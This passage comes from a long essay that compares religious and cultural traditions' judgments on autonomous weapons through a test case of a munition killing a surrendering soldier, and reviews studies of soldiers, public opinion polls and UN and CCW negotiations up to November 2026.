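Critics object that ubuntu in this sense is a modern construction. The philosopher Christian Gade searched written sources and reported in 2011 that writers had used the word since 1846, but for most of that time to mean a good human quality. They began to call it a philosophy or worldview in the second half of the twentieth century and connected it with the saying about persons only in the 1990s. By then South Africa was leaving apartheid, and its interim constitution of 1993 called for ubuntu rather than victimization. In 1995 several judges of its Constitutional Court cited ubuntu when the court abolished the death penalty.

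Ubuntu can still be a good idea even if it is recent, and Gade's evidence covers only what people wrote. The objection is more damaging to the claim that ubuntu is an ancient African law of war. Ubuntu is also a southern African concept, so it cannot represent the views of the Nuer or the Somali. The judgment on the death penalty may be a better precedent than any claim about antiquity, because it concerned prisoners whom the state had no need to kill, and a soldier who has surrendered is in much the same position.

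### Those who threw the spear and those who pushed them

In *Indigenous Australian laws of war*, White and Kerkhove reconstruct ten laws that they think much of the continent recognized before colonization. Australia has more than 250 First Nations, according to the Lieber Institute, and they probably did not all have the same rules. White and Kerkhove relied on early accounts, and they note that historians had neglected the subject and that much Indigenous knowledge was lost after settlement.

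*Makarrata*, one of the practices in their title, bears directly on killing through others. The anthropologist W. Lloyd Warner described it among the Yolngu of Arnhem Land in the 1930s. After a killing, the two sides met at an agreed place. The men who had "pushed" the killers into killing ran across the open ground first, while the dead man's clan threw spears at them with the stone heads removed. Then the killers ran, and the clan threw spears with the heads on. The matter ended when one of the dead man's kin put a spear through a killer's thigh, and the two groups danced together.

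The Yolngu therefore held both the instigator and the killer to account, and treated the killer more severely. In the test case, the commander would have to face the spears, but which kind depends on how the munition is classed. If it counts as the killer, he is only the instigator, and nobody can run in the munition's place. He is the killer if it counts as a spear, which seems the more natural reading, but that is for Yolngu elders to decide, not readers of Warner. Warner's account also says little about whether anyone had to spare a man who surrendered, and he recorded raids in which men killed sleeping enemies.

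### Captives in eastern North America

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, often went to war to take prisoners, in what the historian Daniel Richter calls "mourning wars". When somebody died, the women of the bereaved household could ask warriors to bring back captives, and the family decided whether to adopt a captive in the dead person's place or have him tortured to death. A loitering munition would have been useless in such a war because it cannot take captives. On this view, a commander who used one to kill an enemy soldier would have wasted a life whose fate was the family's to decide, even though the family might have had the soldier tortured to death.

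The military historian Wayne Lee stresses how much restraint in this region depended on institutions for making peace. The Chickasaw, in what is now Mississippi, had one called the *fanimingo*. An English visitor wrote in 1708 that one people would choose a prominent man from another people as its protector. He was expected to argue against his own people going to war with those who had chosen him, and to warn the people he protected if he failed.

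### What is left at a distance

Many of these restraints worked because the two sides knew each other or would have to live near each other afterwards. A Nuer man picked up a club instead of a spear because he recognized his neighbour. The Yolngu could hold a makarrata only if they knew who had killed whom.

White (2022), in *Hack Backs*, argues that Indigenous Australian laws of war can apply even in cyberspace, where attackers and victims never meet. Some of the duties described here could still apply when the killer is far from the victim. The commander's army has a record of the launch and can learn the dead man's name, so it could pay his family, meet them and require the commander to attend. It could also refuse to use such weapons against a neighbour with whom it must later make peace.

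Mercy at the moment of killing is harder to preserve, because someone has to see the gesture in time, and jamming prevented that in the test case. A video link would help, but the soldier at 14:26 would still be a stranger to whoever was watching, and restraint based on acquaintance never did much for strangers. The Nuer burned the villages of the Dinka, even though the Dinka were also their neighbours. The soldier needed a rule that protected him even from people who didn't know him.

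## Where the traditions agree and where they part

Most of the traditions have some rule that protects a stranger who surrenders, though several long reserved it for particular enemies. They agree much less about whether the commander could release the munition. The table gives the reading of each tradition that seems best supported, with IHL for comparison.

| Tradition | Should the soldier have lived? | Was the release wrong? | Who answers for the death? |
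|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic | Yes, he asked for quarter | Probably, though the mangonel analogy would allow it | The commander, with the state paying |
| Hindu | Yes | Yes in righteous war; for Kautilya, at most unwise | The commander, mostly after his own death |
| Buddhist | Yes, and so should those who fought on | Yes, as an intentional killing; some Mahayana texts excuse compassion | The commander; for Vasubandhu, the whole army |
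| Chinese | Yes for Confucians; for Mohists, his death was a pure loss | Depends on the cause, the need and the results | Whoever neglected precautions |
| Jewish | Probably | Yes for Nevins and Berman, no for Abraham | The commander, perhaps not as a murderer |
| African | Yes under ubuntu; among the Nuer, it depended who he was | Yes under ubuntu; no verdict from custom | The commander's kin or community |
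| Indigenous | Unclear from the written record | No general verdict | The commander, in a Yolngu makarrata |
| IHL | Yes | Disputed | A human, most likely the commander |

Nobody blames the munition, and nearly everyone blames the commander, though for very different reasons. The verdicts on releasing the munition are harder to interpret, because two people may condemn the release for unrelated reasons. Changing one fact at a time helps separate those reasons, because a verdict that stays the same when a fact changes did not depend on that fact.

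### Five changes to the case

Suppose that, out of a thousand enemies who try to surrender, a rifle company wrongly shoots ten and munitions like this one kill three (the figures are invented). A Mohist would favour the munitions, and Kautilya and Sunzi would have less reason to think them unwise. Khalife and Esma'iltabar would need a new argument if the munitions were also better at telling soldiers from civilians. But the objections based on legal capacity (Muhammad and Rahmani), intention (Majid) and refusal (Berman) do not depend on the error rate.

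An average also doesn't show who the victims are. Frightened soldiers make many kinds of mistakes, whereas copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way. The munitions' three victims might all be men who surrendered by holding a rifle above their heads, and the better average would not protect the next man who did the same.

Almost everyone allows munitions that only intercept missiles. Nevins, Berman, and Muhammad and Rahmani all leave room for such defences, and for a Buddhist the target is not a living being. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who refused to use a well-sweep may be the only one who would still object. The demand for capacity, or for an agent that can refuse, must therefore apply only to attacks on people. But an interceptor still has to identify missiles correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet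 for a missile and shot it down, killing its two crew.

A munition that reliably recognized surrender would have spared the soldier at 14:26 and perhaps killed a man who was still advancing five minutes later. That would satisfy most IHL lawyers, Kautilya, and a Muslim jurist who reasons from the rules on fire. Buddhists would object, because their five conditions for killing do not include whether the victim has surrendered. A follower of Manu would want the munition to spare the frightened, the sleeping and the merely curious as well, and a Muslim jurist would want it to spare a man who had just professed Islam among the trees. Engineers would therefore need a different list of signs for each tradition. Berman might also be unsatisfied, because holding fire when sensors detect raised hands would be carrying out an order rather than refusing one.

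The commander could already recall the munition until its final dive. Letting him recall it until impact would give him eight more seconds but wouldn't change any tradition's verdict, because without pictures he had no reason to send the signal. A video link would matter much more, since somebody could then see the rifle go up. It would resolve most of the Islamic objection about capacity and give a human the chance to refuse. In the Buddhist view, however, a commander who watches and lets the munition continue is worse off with the link, because he knows exactly whom he is killing.

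Lang reports that Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to act as a "fail-safe", taking over whenever a situation becomes morally complex. This safeguard would not have helped without the video link, because someone has to notice the complexity first, and the munition's software had registered an ordinary match.

If the munition targets only equipment, the traditions' judgments depend on whether anyone is inside. Few people in any tradition would object to destroying an unattended radar. But a truck has a driver, and the armies in the Mahabharata agreed never to strike drivers, whereas IHL lets an army attack them if they are soldiers. The mangonel analogy works better here than in the open field, because a crew behind armour is much like a garrison behind a wall. A Buddhist commander might say he wanted to destroy only the truck, but he could hardly attack a moving truck without accepting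 that the driver would probably die.

Buddhists would also consider harm to animals. Writing for the ICRC, Andrew Bartles-Smith retells a story in which the god Sakka, fleeing from a demon army, turns his own army around so that his chariot poles will not hit birds' nests. Bartles-Smith notes that the Geneva Conventions mention animals only as livestock. If an autonomous weapon's target profile for "supply transport" included pack animals, the Conventions would allow it to treat them as equipment, but Buddhists would object.

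### Facts, categories and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Khalife and Esma'iltabar assume a machine that cannot discriminate, while Kahn imagines one that discriminates better than soldiers, so they might agree about what is right if they were judging the same machine. Trials could settle much of this if people agreed on what to measure. Someone who counts wrongful deaths overall would grade the munition differently from someone who counts failures for each gesture.

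Other disagreements are about how to classify the munition. Buddhist monks would have to decide whether it is more like a pit or a messenger, Muslim jurists whether it is more like a mangonel, a hunting dog or a driven animal, and Yolngu elders whether it is more like a spear or the man who throws it. The classification can reverse a verdict even when the judge's values stay the same.

Comparing the cases closely will often settle a question of category that test results cannot. Many of these classifications reflect a concern with whether another mind, able to do otherwise, came between the commander and the death. None did in the test case, so the munition belongs with the devices, and the commander remains responsible. This argument is not quite neutral, because people can choose a category to suit the answer they want. A jurist who already favours the munition has a motive to compare it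 to the mangonel. But he must then defend the comparison, and other jurists can show where it fails.

The remaining dispute is about whether a responsible person must intend each death. Majid thinks so, and Berman requires someone who can refuse at the moment of killing, which comes close to the same demand. The jurists who allowed the mangonel required only a general intention to hit fighters, and so, in effect, does Kahn. Majid and Kahn would still disagree even if the munition had a perfect record and both accepted that it was a weapon and not an agent, because they differ over values.

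Buddhists do not fit on either side of this disagreement. Majid argues that intending to kill a particular person is part of what makes a killing lawful. Under the Vinaya, the Buddhist monastic code, causing a death counts as killing only if it is intended, and a general intention to kill is enough to convict. A Buddhist can therefore agree that a human should be responsible for every death without thinking that this makes any of them acceptable.

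### A dispute inside each tradition

Western writers are on both sides of the dispute over intention. Lang describes three approaches in Western ethics, based on rules, consequences and character. Supporters of autonomous weapons can appeal to rules, because engineers might program a machine to obey the law, and to consequences, because such machines might kill fewer civilians. Many of the strongest critics start from character. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Lang cites, concede part of Arkin's argument but reply that soldiers develop courage and wisdom by facing danger and making decisions, and that if robots do the fighting, the people who design and control them will take death more casually.

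Hejdahl's Confucian argument about the habit of mercy is very similar. On this question, Confucians and Western virtue ethicists are closer to each other than to Arkin. Among ancient Chinese thinkers, the Mohists would be closest to Arkin's position.

Western soldiers have also disagreed in practice about whom they may kill. While fighting in Spain, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, a shot Manu would have forbidden. The American philosopher Michael Walzer discusses such cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and concludes that the rules of war permitted the shot, but that refusals like Orwell's come close to the heart of those rules.

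The other traditions are also split, where there is enough evidence to tell. Most classical jurists accepted a general intention from a mangonel's crew, but Majid rejects it for robots. Rabbi Abraham accepts autonomous weapons, while Berman rejects them. Followers of Manu and of Kautilya disagree about fair fighting, and supporters of ubuntu can argue for or against the weapons. The written record of Indigenous rules is too thin to show whether those traditions are split too.

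It is easy to find a dissenter in a tradition with two thousand years of books, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Frettingham and Hwang point out that a principle may be central in one tradition and marginal in another. The Mohists died out as a school long ago, and Abraham is only one rabbi. But most jurists permitted the mangonel, and Kautilya was not a marginal figure. Nobody seems to have counted opinions across all these traditions. Until somebody does, the safest conclusion is that a person's tradition is a poor guide to whether he thinks someone must intend each death.

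The traditions differ more clearly on some other questions. Buddhists count the death of a soldier who fought to the end as a harm that follows the killer, while most other traditions covered here do not, at least in a just war. They would disagree in the same way if the commander had used a rifle instead of an autonomous weapon.

### How people agree without sharing reasons

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies can live in a stable democracy. He thought they could all reach the same political principles from their own premises. He contrasted this overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. His test was whether each side would still support the principle if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics or Protestants would have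 stopped tolerating the other side if they had become dominant, because both held that a ruler should suppress false doctrine.

The equivalent test for a treaty rule requiring human control is whether a government would keep the rule after building far better machines than its rivals. Someone who shares Berman's or Majid's reasons would keep it, but a Mohist would drop it as soon as the machines reduced harm overall. Rawls had a similar worry about utilitarians, who might restrict some people's liberties if that raised total welfare. His theory therefore predicts that the rule would have a core of principled supporters, along with others who would abandon it as the technology improved.

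But Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, and his typical example of a *modus vivendi* is a treaty between rival states. Frettingham and Hwang also report the criticism that his consensus requires everyone to accept a liberal idea of the self, which many Confucians would not accept.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea across cultures, suggesting that civilizations could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right. In his best-known example, reform-minded Buddhists in Thailand support human rights and democracy because of their commitment to non-violence, without adopting Western ideas about the individual. One such Buddhist, the activist Sulak Sivaraksa, derives the values behind human rights from generosity, from not exploiting oneself or others, and from cultivating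 "seeds of peace within the mind", according to the Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996).

Sulak distinguishes his Buddhism from that of the Thai establishment, so the example shows disagreement within a culture as well as agreement between cultures. Barnhart (2004), in *An Overlapping Consensus*, credits Taylor with distinguishing a tradition from what Rawls called a comprehensive doctrine. This distinction is useful for discussing autonomous weapons because a tradition can contain several answers to whether someone must intend each death, while a doctrine should have only one.

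Peetush (2003), in *Cultural Diversity, Non-Western Communities, and Human Rights*, gives a simpler example of traditions agreeing for different reasons. Liberals reject slavery because it violates individual freedom, while Muslims may appeal to divine law, Hindus and Buddhists to non-violence and compassion, and Aboriginal Canadians to trust, kindness, sharing and strength. This agreement is fairly recent. Most classical Muslim jurists let a ruler enslave prisoners of war, and many Westerners who admired liberty owned slaves. A tradition that now permits autonomous weapons could therefore come to forbid them, or the reverse.

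Under Taylor's approach, negotiators should agree on what commanders must do and leave the reasons out of the treaty, because terms like "dignity" are disputed. The Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma, whom Taylor cites, objected that "dignity" belongs to the same Western philosophy that produced human rights, and preferred to speak of spiritual and material well-being. Taylor thinks "dignity" may be too culture-bound and "well-being" too vague, but that this does not matter if people can agree on the conduct itself.

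Whether the law frames the rule as a right or a duty may still matter. Taylor observes that the holder of a right can in principle waive it. If a soldier has a right to a human decision about his life, he could give it up, for example by agreeing to surrender to a machine. But if a Hindu warrior has a duty to face his opponent himself, the opponent cannot release him from it. A treaty that placed a duty on commanders, without mentioning rights, would suit both views.

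In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that judges who disagree about the purpose of a law can often agree on who should win a case, and that they give only as much theory as the case needs. He also noted that when people disagree about an abstraction, they often move to something more particular. This predicts that negotiators will do better with specific rules than with a general one. The changed cases support the prediction, since nearly everyone accepts interceptors and attacks on an unattended radar without settling why. A rule that somebody must watch live pictures before any strike on a person would be similarly specific, but it would satisfy fewer people.

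People can also agree on an abstraction and leave the particulars for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and considers such agreements crucial to writing constitutions. "Human control" could play the same role in a treaty, but a constitution usually comes with courts that can work out what its phrases require, and the CCW has no court of its own.

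In *Thick and Thin*, first published in 1994, Walzer (2019) distinguishes a society's thick morality, which is its detailed moral ideas, from the thin morality that strangers share. He recalls television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He could support them at once, although their detailed ideas of justice surely differed from his. Thin morality consists of "reiterated features" of thick moralities, as Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes him, and includes objections to tyranny and brutality.

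Walzer's marchers could together condemn the brutality of killing a man who has surrendered. Human control is closer to a procedure, and Walzer does not count shared procedures as thin morality. His account therefore implies wide support for sparing people who surrender and weaker support for any particular arrangement of operators and video links. Even the rule against killing people who surrender has had large exceptions, such as the Nuer raids on the Dinka and the killing of a conquered city's men in Deuteronomy. Peetush observes that people who commit atrocities claim that their victims deserved it or were not fully human, and rarely reject the rule itself. A treaty would therefore need to specify whom the rule protects.

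### What "human control" could conceal

Shared wording can hide disagreement. Nearly everyone condemns cruel punishment, as Peetush points out, but some countries execute criminals or cut off the hands of thieves, and Canada does neither. People can likewise mean different things by "human control". Berman would say it requires someone who can refuse each strike, while a supporter of ubuntu would say it requires someone who can respond to an appeal for mercy. A jurist who cites the mangonel as a precedent could say that the commander exercised control when he aimed the munition at the infantry. A Mohist might question the need for human control if the machine makes fewer mistakes without it.

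On one reading of "human control," the commander has it because he limits the munition's area and time of operation and can recall it. Under that reading, his government could sign a treaty requiring human control and still use the same munition.

The more abstractly people compare traditions, the more agreement they find. *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics* (Ziesche, 2023) compares ten non-Western concepts with Western AI ethics and rates seven as fully compatible and three as partly compatible. The ratings are high partly because the paper summarizes the concepts so generally. *Dharma*, for instance, becomes the principle that motive, means and consequences should all be righteous, which hardly anyone would dispute. There would have been more disagreement, including among Hindus, about whether a warrior may let a machine choose whom to kill.

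A government's signature is also poor evidence of what its people believe. At the workshop where Taylor presented his paper, Donald Emmerson objected that authoritarian states leave little room for an unforced consensus to form, according to Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996). Frettingham and Hwang report a related doubt from James Turner Johnson, who wondered whether the worldwide acceptance of IHL reflects a common idea of justice in war or continuing Western dominance, and leaned towards the latter.

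Rawls thought agreement on principles was worthless unless people also agreed on how to apply them and what counts as evidence. For human control, negotiators would have to agree on which tests a weapon must pass, who sees the results, and how much a commander must be able to see after launch. Before signing, they could find out how far apart they are by asking one another whether the rule would allow the strike at 14:26 and whether a video link would change the answer.

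## Whether religious teaching changes what soldiers and publics accept

A jurist's or monk's condemnation of the munition's release affects the battlefield only if commanders, or the governments and voters behind them, act on it. There is little evidence about whether they would. Researchers have asked religious scholars, soldiers and chaplains about killing in war, and pollsters have asked the public about autonomous weapons, but hardly anyone has studied the two subjects together.

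### Thirty religious scholars in Pakistan

In *An Islamic Perspective on Restraint in War* (2021), Ahmad, Rahmani and colleagues measured opinions before and after religious teaching. Their study, a joint project of the ICRC and the International Islamic University in Islamabad, began with three hypotheses: that some Muslim armed groups do not feel bound by IHL because they consider it alien; that these groups excuse their violations by citing necessity, coercion and reprisal; and that teaching them the Islamic rules of war would improve their conduct.

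The researchers sent twenty questions to 335 religious scholars across Pakistan, including Hanafis, Salafis and Shias. They then invited forty scholars to a two-day workshop, and 25 men and five women came. The lecturers taught both IHL and Islamic law, and spent much of the time on excuses for breaking the rules. The study cites an old precedent on reprisals, in which the Christians of Mosul had broken a treaty with the caliph al-Mansur, and he asked whether he could do the same to them. The jurist Abu Hanifa said no, although the treaty allowed it, because nobody may kill one innocent person for what another has done.

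The participants filled in the questionnaire before the workshop and again at the end. The table shows how many of the thirty answered yes to selected questions.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| May one side break the rules of war if the enemy does? | 12 | 5 |
| Does necessity permit violations? | 21 | 14 |
| Is a superior's command a valid excuse? | 7 | 6 |
| Are suicide attacks permissible in war? | 9 | 6 |
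| May an army kill prisoners or take them as hostages? | 14 | 4 |
| May it injure a suspicious prisoner to get information? | 13 | 4 |
| Must individuals obey a treaty that their state has signed? | 18 | 6 |

The answers on killing prisoners are the most relevant to the test case. At least ten of the thirty scholars changed their minds, too many to explain by careless answers. The soldier with his rifle above his head was not yet a prisoner, but a scholar who no longer thinks an army may kill captives has less reason to accept the killing of that soldier.

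The answers on treaties moved the other way, and Ahmad and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the participants had concluded that God's law binds a fighter directly, whatever his government signs, or perhaps someone swapped two labels. There is at least one other mistake, since the later answers on reprisal add up to 31. If the change is real, it is a problem for Muhammad and Rahmani's appeal to the Geneva Conventions, because an individual fighter could reply that he never signed them.

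Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the study affirms all three hypotheses, which is more than it can support. The hypotheses are about armed groups, but no fighters took part. No comparison group heard only the lectures on IHL, so it is impossible to tell whether the religious arguments changed people's minds. The participants may also have given the answers their hosts hoped for, and nobody seems to have asked them again months later.

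Some fighters who break the rules already have religious teaching. The Pakistani Taliban defended their December 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar by citing the Prophet's reported answer about children killed in night raids. Classical jurists also used this text to permit the mangonel, a siege catapult. Hanafi jurists, whose school of law many of these fighters follow, apply it only when an attack is unavoidable and children die by accident despite every precaution. So a teacher would have to persuade the fighters to give up one religious argument for another.

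### Buddhist soldiers and the precept against killing

Researchers in Myanmar interviewed twelve middle- and senior-ranking Buddhist combatants from the army, ethnic armed organisations and other forces. Many admitted breaking the precept against killing and expressed regret. Some tried not to kill on important religious days, such as the full moon of Waso. One recalled that on such days he and his comrades stayed in their bases or changed patrol routes to avoid meeting the enemy.

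This is a rare report of religion changing what soldiers do, but it relies on very few people's accounts of their own conduct. Some may have exaggerated their devotion. None of them excused a killing as unintentional, although many Buddhists in Myanmar believe that unintended harm carries no guilt. A commander would find that excuse more tempting if an autonomous weapon had selected the person it killed.

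Religion may also help soldiers fight without restraining them. In *Shelter for You Nirvana for Our Sons*, Kent (2008) studied whether monks and soldiers in and around the Sri Lankan army during the civil war believed that firing at the enemy created bad karma, and how monks preached to men on their way to battle. He found that people used the idea of karma to interpret what happened on the battlefield and what it would mean for soldiers and their families. In *Buddhist Militarism Beyond Texts*, Frydenlund (2017) observed monks' rituals in the same war. These rituals, Frydenlund found, conveyed support for the state's military efforts without undermining the monks' religious authority, so a monk's presence at an army base is poor evidence of restraint.

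Surveys of Sri Lankan forces do not show whether Buddhist teaching changes what soldiers accept. *Protection of human rights and compliance with principles of international humanitarian law*, a University of Colombo study, assesses the effect of legal training on the army and does not examine Buddhist teaching.

*In their own words* is a study of Buddhist chaplains with active-duty experience in the US military. The chaplains believed they kept the precept against killing by not personally killing anyone, by reducing overall harm and by changing the intention behind military violence. They can fairly give the first reason because chaplains do not fight. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon might also give it, since he never pulls a trigger, but that excuse fails under the monastic rule on pits.

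The ICRC has tried to bring Buddhist teaching into military training. In March 2021 it presented its Buddhism project to the instructors who teach IHL to Sri Lanka's security forces. In 2026 it followed with slides for soldiers, *Buddhist Guidance and Support for Armed Forces*, by Andrew Bartles-Smith. He advises combatants to encourage enemies to surrender, to capture or disable them when feasible, and to kill precisely if they must. He wants commanders to consider the harm of every action from the earliest planning, including the choice of weapons. He also holds soldiers responsible for what their comrades do, and says an accidental killing may be a failure of heedfulness.

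The slides do not mention autonomous weapons, but a commander who followed them could hardly have released a munition that recognized only one gesture of surrender. It is less clear that soldiers will follow them. Bartles-Smith concedes that training in Buddhist-majority armies is overwhelmingly secular, and that some Buddhist fighters regard their religion as a handicap. He cites research, much of it from the US military, showing that meditation reduces stress and fatigue. This may well help soldiers think clearly under fire, but the research doesn't show that soldiers who meditate spare more enemies.

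The secular training also means that these armies' conduct is weak evidence of what Buddhist teaching could do. Michael Charney argues in *Buddhism and International Humanitarian Law* that the court of pre-colonial Myanmar set Buddhist-inspired limits on warfare. Soldiers forgot them after the British removed the king and his standing army fell apart, which suggests that the limits depended on the court and the army as well as on belief.

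### Orders, comrades and religion

The ICRC has published two large studies of why fighters obey or break the rules of war. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004) led the organization to concentrate for about a decade on training, orders and penalties. In *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn gave more weight to values. They concluded that restraint is more likely to hold when soldiers see it as part of their identity and not only as the law.

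Ahmad and colleagues summarize the later study as finding that the influences on a fighter depend on how his force is organized. In state armies and centralized armed groups, these influences are the top leadership, junior commanders, written rules and loyalty among comrades. In looser groups, the group's aims and any global ideology it identifies with matter more, and religious values are often a major influence. These categories overlap, since a devout sergeant is both a junior commander and a source of religious values. The summary does not measure how much each contributes.

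If this is right, religious teaching has the least independent influence in state armies with a firm chain of command, which are also the forces most likely to own advanced autonomous weapons. In these armies, a religious objection would matter mainly if it affected orders or manuals. If the army in the test case had forbidden the release of any munition unless someone could watch for surrenders, the commander would probably have obeyed, whatever his religion.

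Comrades would have had less influence on the commander than on a rifleman. A rifleman who shoots a man with raised hands may have to face the disgust of the rest of his section, but in the commander's case, nobody on his side saw the man die.

### Polls on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed about 1,000 Americans on robotic weapons that "independently make targeting and firing decisions". Of the respondents, 39 per cent were strongly opposed and 16 per cent somewhat opposed. Opposition was higher among active-duty troops, though a sample of that size contains very few of them.

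In late 2020 the research company Ipsos ran the broadest poll, interviewing about 19,000 adults online in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. Ipsos explained that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets a human chooses, and asked people how they felt about using such weapons in war. Overall, 42 per cent were strongly opposed and 19 per cent somewhat opposed. Two thirds of the opponents, or about 40 per cent of everyone interviewed, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill".

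Opposition ranged from about three quarters in Sweden and Turkey to a little over a third in India. Religion does not obviously explain this. Sweden is one of the world's least religious countries and Turkey is mostly Muslim, yet their results were almost the same. India is mostly Hindu, but it also has armed disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and an online sample there leaves out much of the rural population. Threat does not explain the pattern neatly either, since Turkey had fought armed groups for decades and was already exporting armed drones. With one figure per country, researchers cannot separate religion from threat, wealth, trust in the army or how people understood the question.

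Experiments are better at isolating a cause because researchers randomly assign the information each participant receives. Michael Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones, but found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Many of their respondents therefore seem closer to the Mohists than to Majid or Berman.

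All these figures are dated. The Ipsos poll came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made small attack drones familiar from the news, and no poll of similar breadth seems to have appeared since the start of 2025. People may have become more tolerant of such weapons after watching them defend a country they sympathize with, or less tolerant after living under them.

No study seems to have tested whether a religious argument changes anyone's view of autonomous weapons, and this is the most important gap in the research. Researchers could easily run such a study by describing the death at 14:26 to Muslim officers and randomly assigning them to read the argument from quarter, a secular argument of the same length, or nothing. They could then ask whether the release was acceptable, and ask again six months later. The workshop in Pakistan suggests that religious scholars might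 change their views considerably, at least in the short term.

### Whether public opinion should count

These attitudes may have legal weight as "public conscience" under the Martens clause. Sparrow's comparison with desecrated corpses also gives a moral reason to take them seriously, because it implies that disrespect is partly a matter of convention. If most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for his life, then sending one does express contempt, which is a reason not to do it.

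The polls are weak evidence for the claim about what most people feel. People may oppose autonomous weapons because they distrust the software or oppose war in general. Even the 40 per cent who agreed that the weapons cross a moral line may have felt only unease.

Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins object that many things sway public opinion besides good moral reasons. Suppose that a country at war asks its enemy to send only white soldiers against it, because its people consider it degrading to be killed by anyone else. That request deserves no weight. But suppose its people believe that copper pollutes the soul, and ask the enemy not to use bullets that contain it. If other bullets work equally well, it seems wrong to ignore the request, even for someone who thinks the belief is superstition. So a convention can deserve respect without a sound argument behind it, provided it is not vicious.

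Social taboos deserve only limited respect. In a society where touching a stranger with the left hand is an insult, a rescuer should still use both hands to pull a woman out of a burning car. Likewise, an army may use copper bullets despite a taboo against them if they would end the war much sooner and with less suffering. On this view, public revulsion is a real but weak reason against autonomous weapons, and it is outweighed if the machines would save many lives.

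That seems right, though a weak reason can still decide a case when little weighs against it. If the commander could have used riflemen to stop thirty men on open farmland without more deaths, respect for what people find degrading would count against the munition. It would count for much less in Kahn's example, where the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians.

It also matters whose attitudes these are. In the copper example, they are the attitudes of the people the bullets will hit, while a poll of the attacking country measures the attitudes of people the weapon does not endanger. If the two publics disagree, the dead soldier's own people have the better claim to be heard, so his religion could matter even if the commander does not share it.

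Religious critics of autonomous weapons have little reason to base their argument on polls. Horowitz's experiments suggest that public opposition would shrink once a rival started building the weapons, and a duty to spare someone who asks for quarter does not depend on public approval.

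## How governments have voted and argued

Governments have voted on autonomous weapons at the United Nations every year since 2023 and have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade. They mostly talk about procedure, security and international humanitarian law. They rarely mention religion, even when their constitutions are based on it.

### What states agreed in November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, however many states support it. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that 76 states had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The team also counts 130 states that support a legally binding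 instrument in general.

The expert group adopted its final report early on 5 September. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening it. They narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to IHL. References to design, development, predictability, reliability and ethical considerations were removed.

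Some of these cuts affect the test case, in which the munition's maker had tested only one gesture of surrender. A text that leaves out design and reliability covers that limited testing less fully. The cuts also removed the reference to ethical considerations, which was the most obvious place in the text for an argument from quarter, cetana or ubuntu.

The CCW's review conference followed from 16 to 21 November. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), says that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. A year earlier, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, Russia had said it was committed to the CCW and called for strengthening it.

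After talks through the last night, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express. Rauf adds that Russia had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

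Campaigners rightly called the new mandate watered down, but it goes slightly further than the 2023 one. The experts' task is now to formulate the instrument itself, rather than "a set of elements of an instrument".

If the CCW stays blocked, Rauf expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider negotiating a treaty outside it, as an earlier group did for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process of 2007–08. Such a treaty can be stricter because no state has a veto, but it binds only the states that join, and the main producers of cluster munitions did not join the 2008 treaty.

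### Counting the vote of 1 December 2025

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show which governments disagree. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the plenary vote of December 2025 as 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Another 16 members cast no vote.

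Governments could vote yes without conceding much. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations". It also recognizes that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, a point with which Arkin and Kahn would agree.

Seven of the thirteen states that opposed it or abstained have Christian majorities: Belarus, Burundi, Russia, the United States, Argentina, Nicaragua and Poland. Three have Muslim majorities, Israel has a Jewish one, and in China and North Korea most people have no formal religion. None of the thirteen has a Hindu or Buddhist majority.

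The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) has 57 members, 56 of which belong to the UN. None of the 56 voted against the resolution and three abstained (about 5 per cent). Of the other 137 UN members, ten voted against or abstained (about 7 per cent). These numbers are so small that two more abstentions by OIC members would have made their percentage the higher one.

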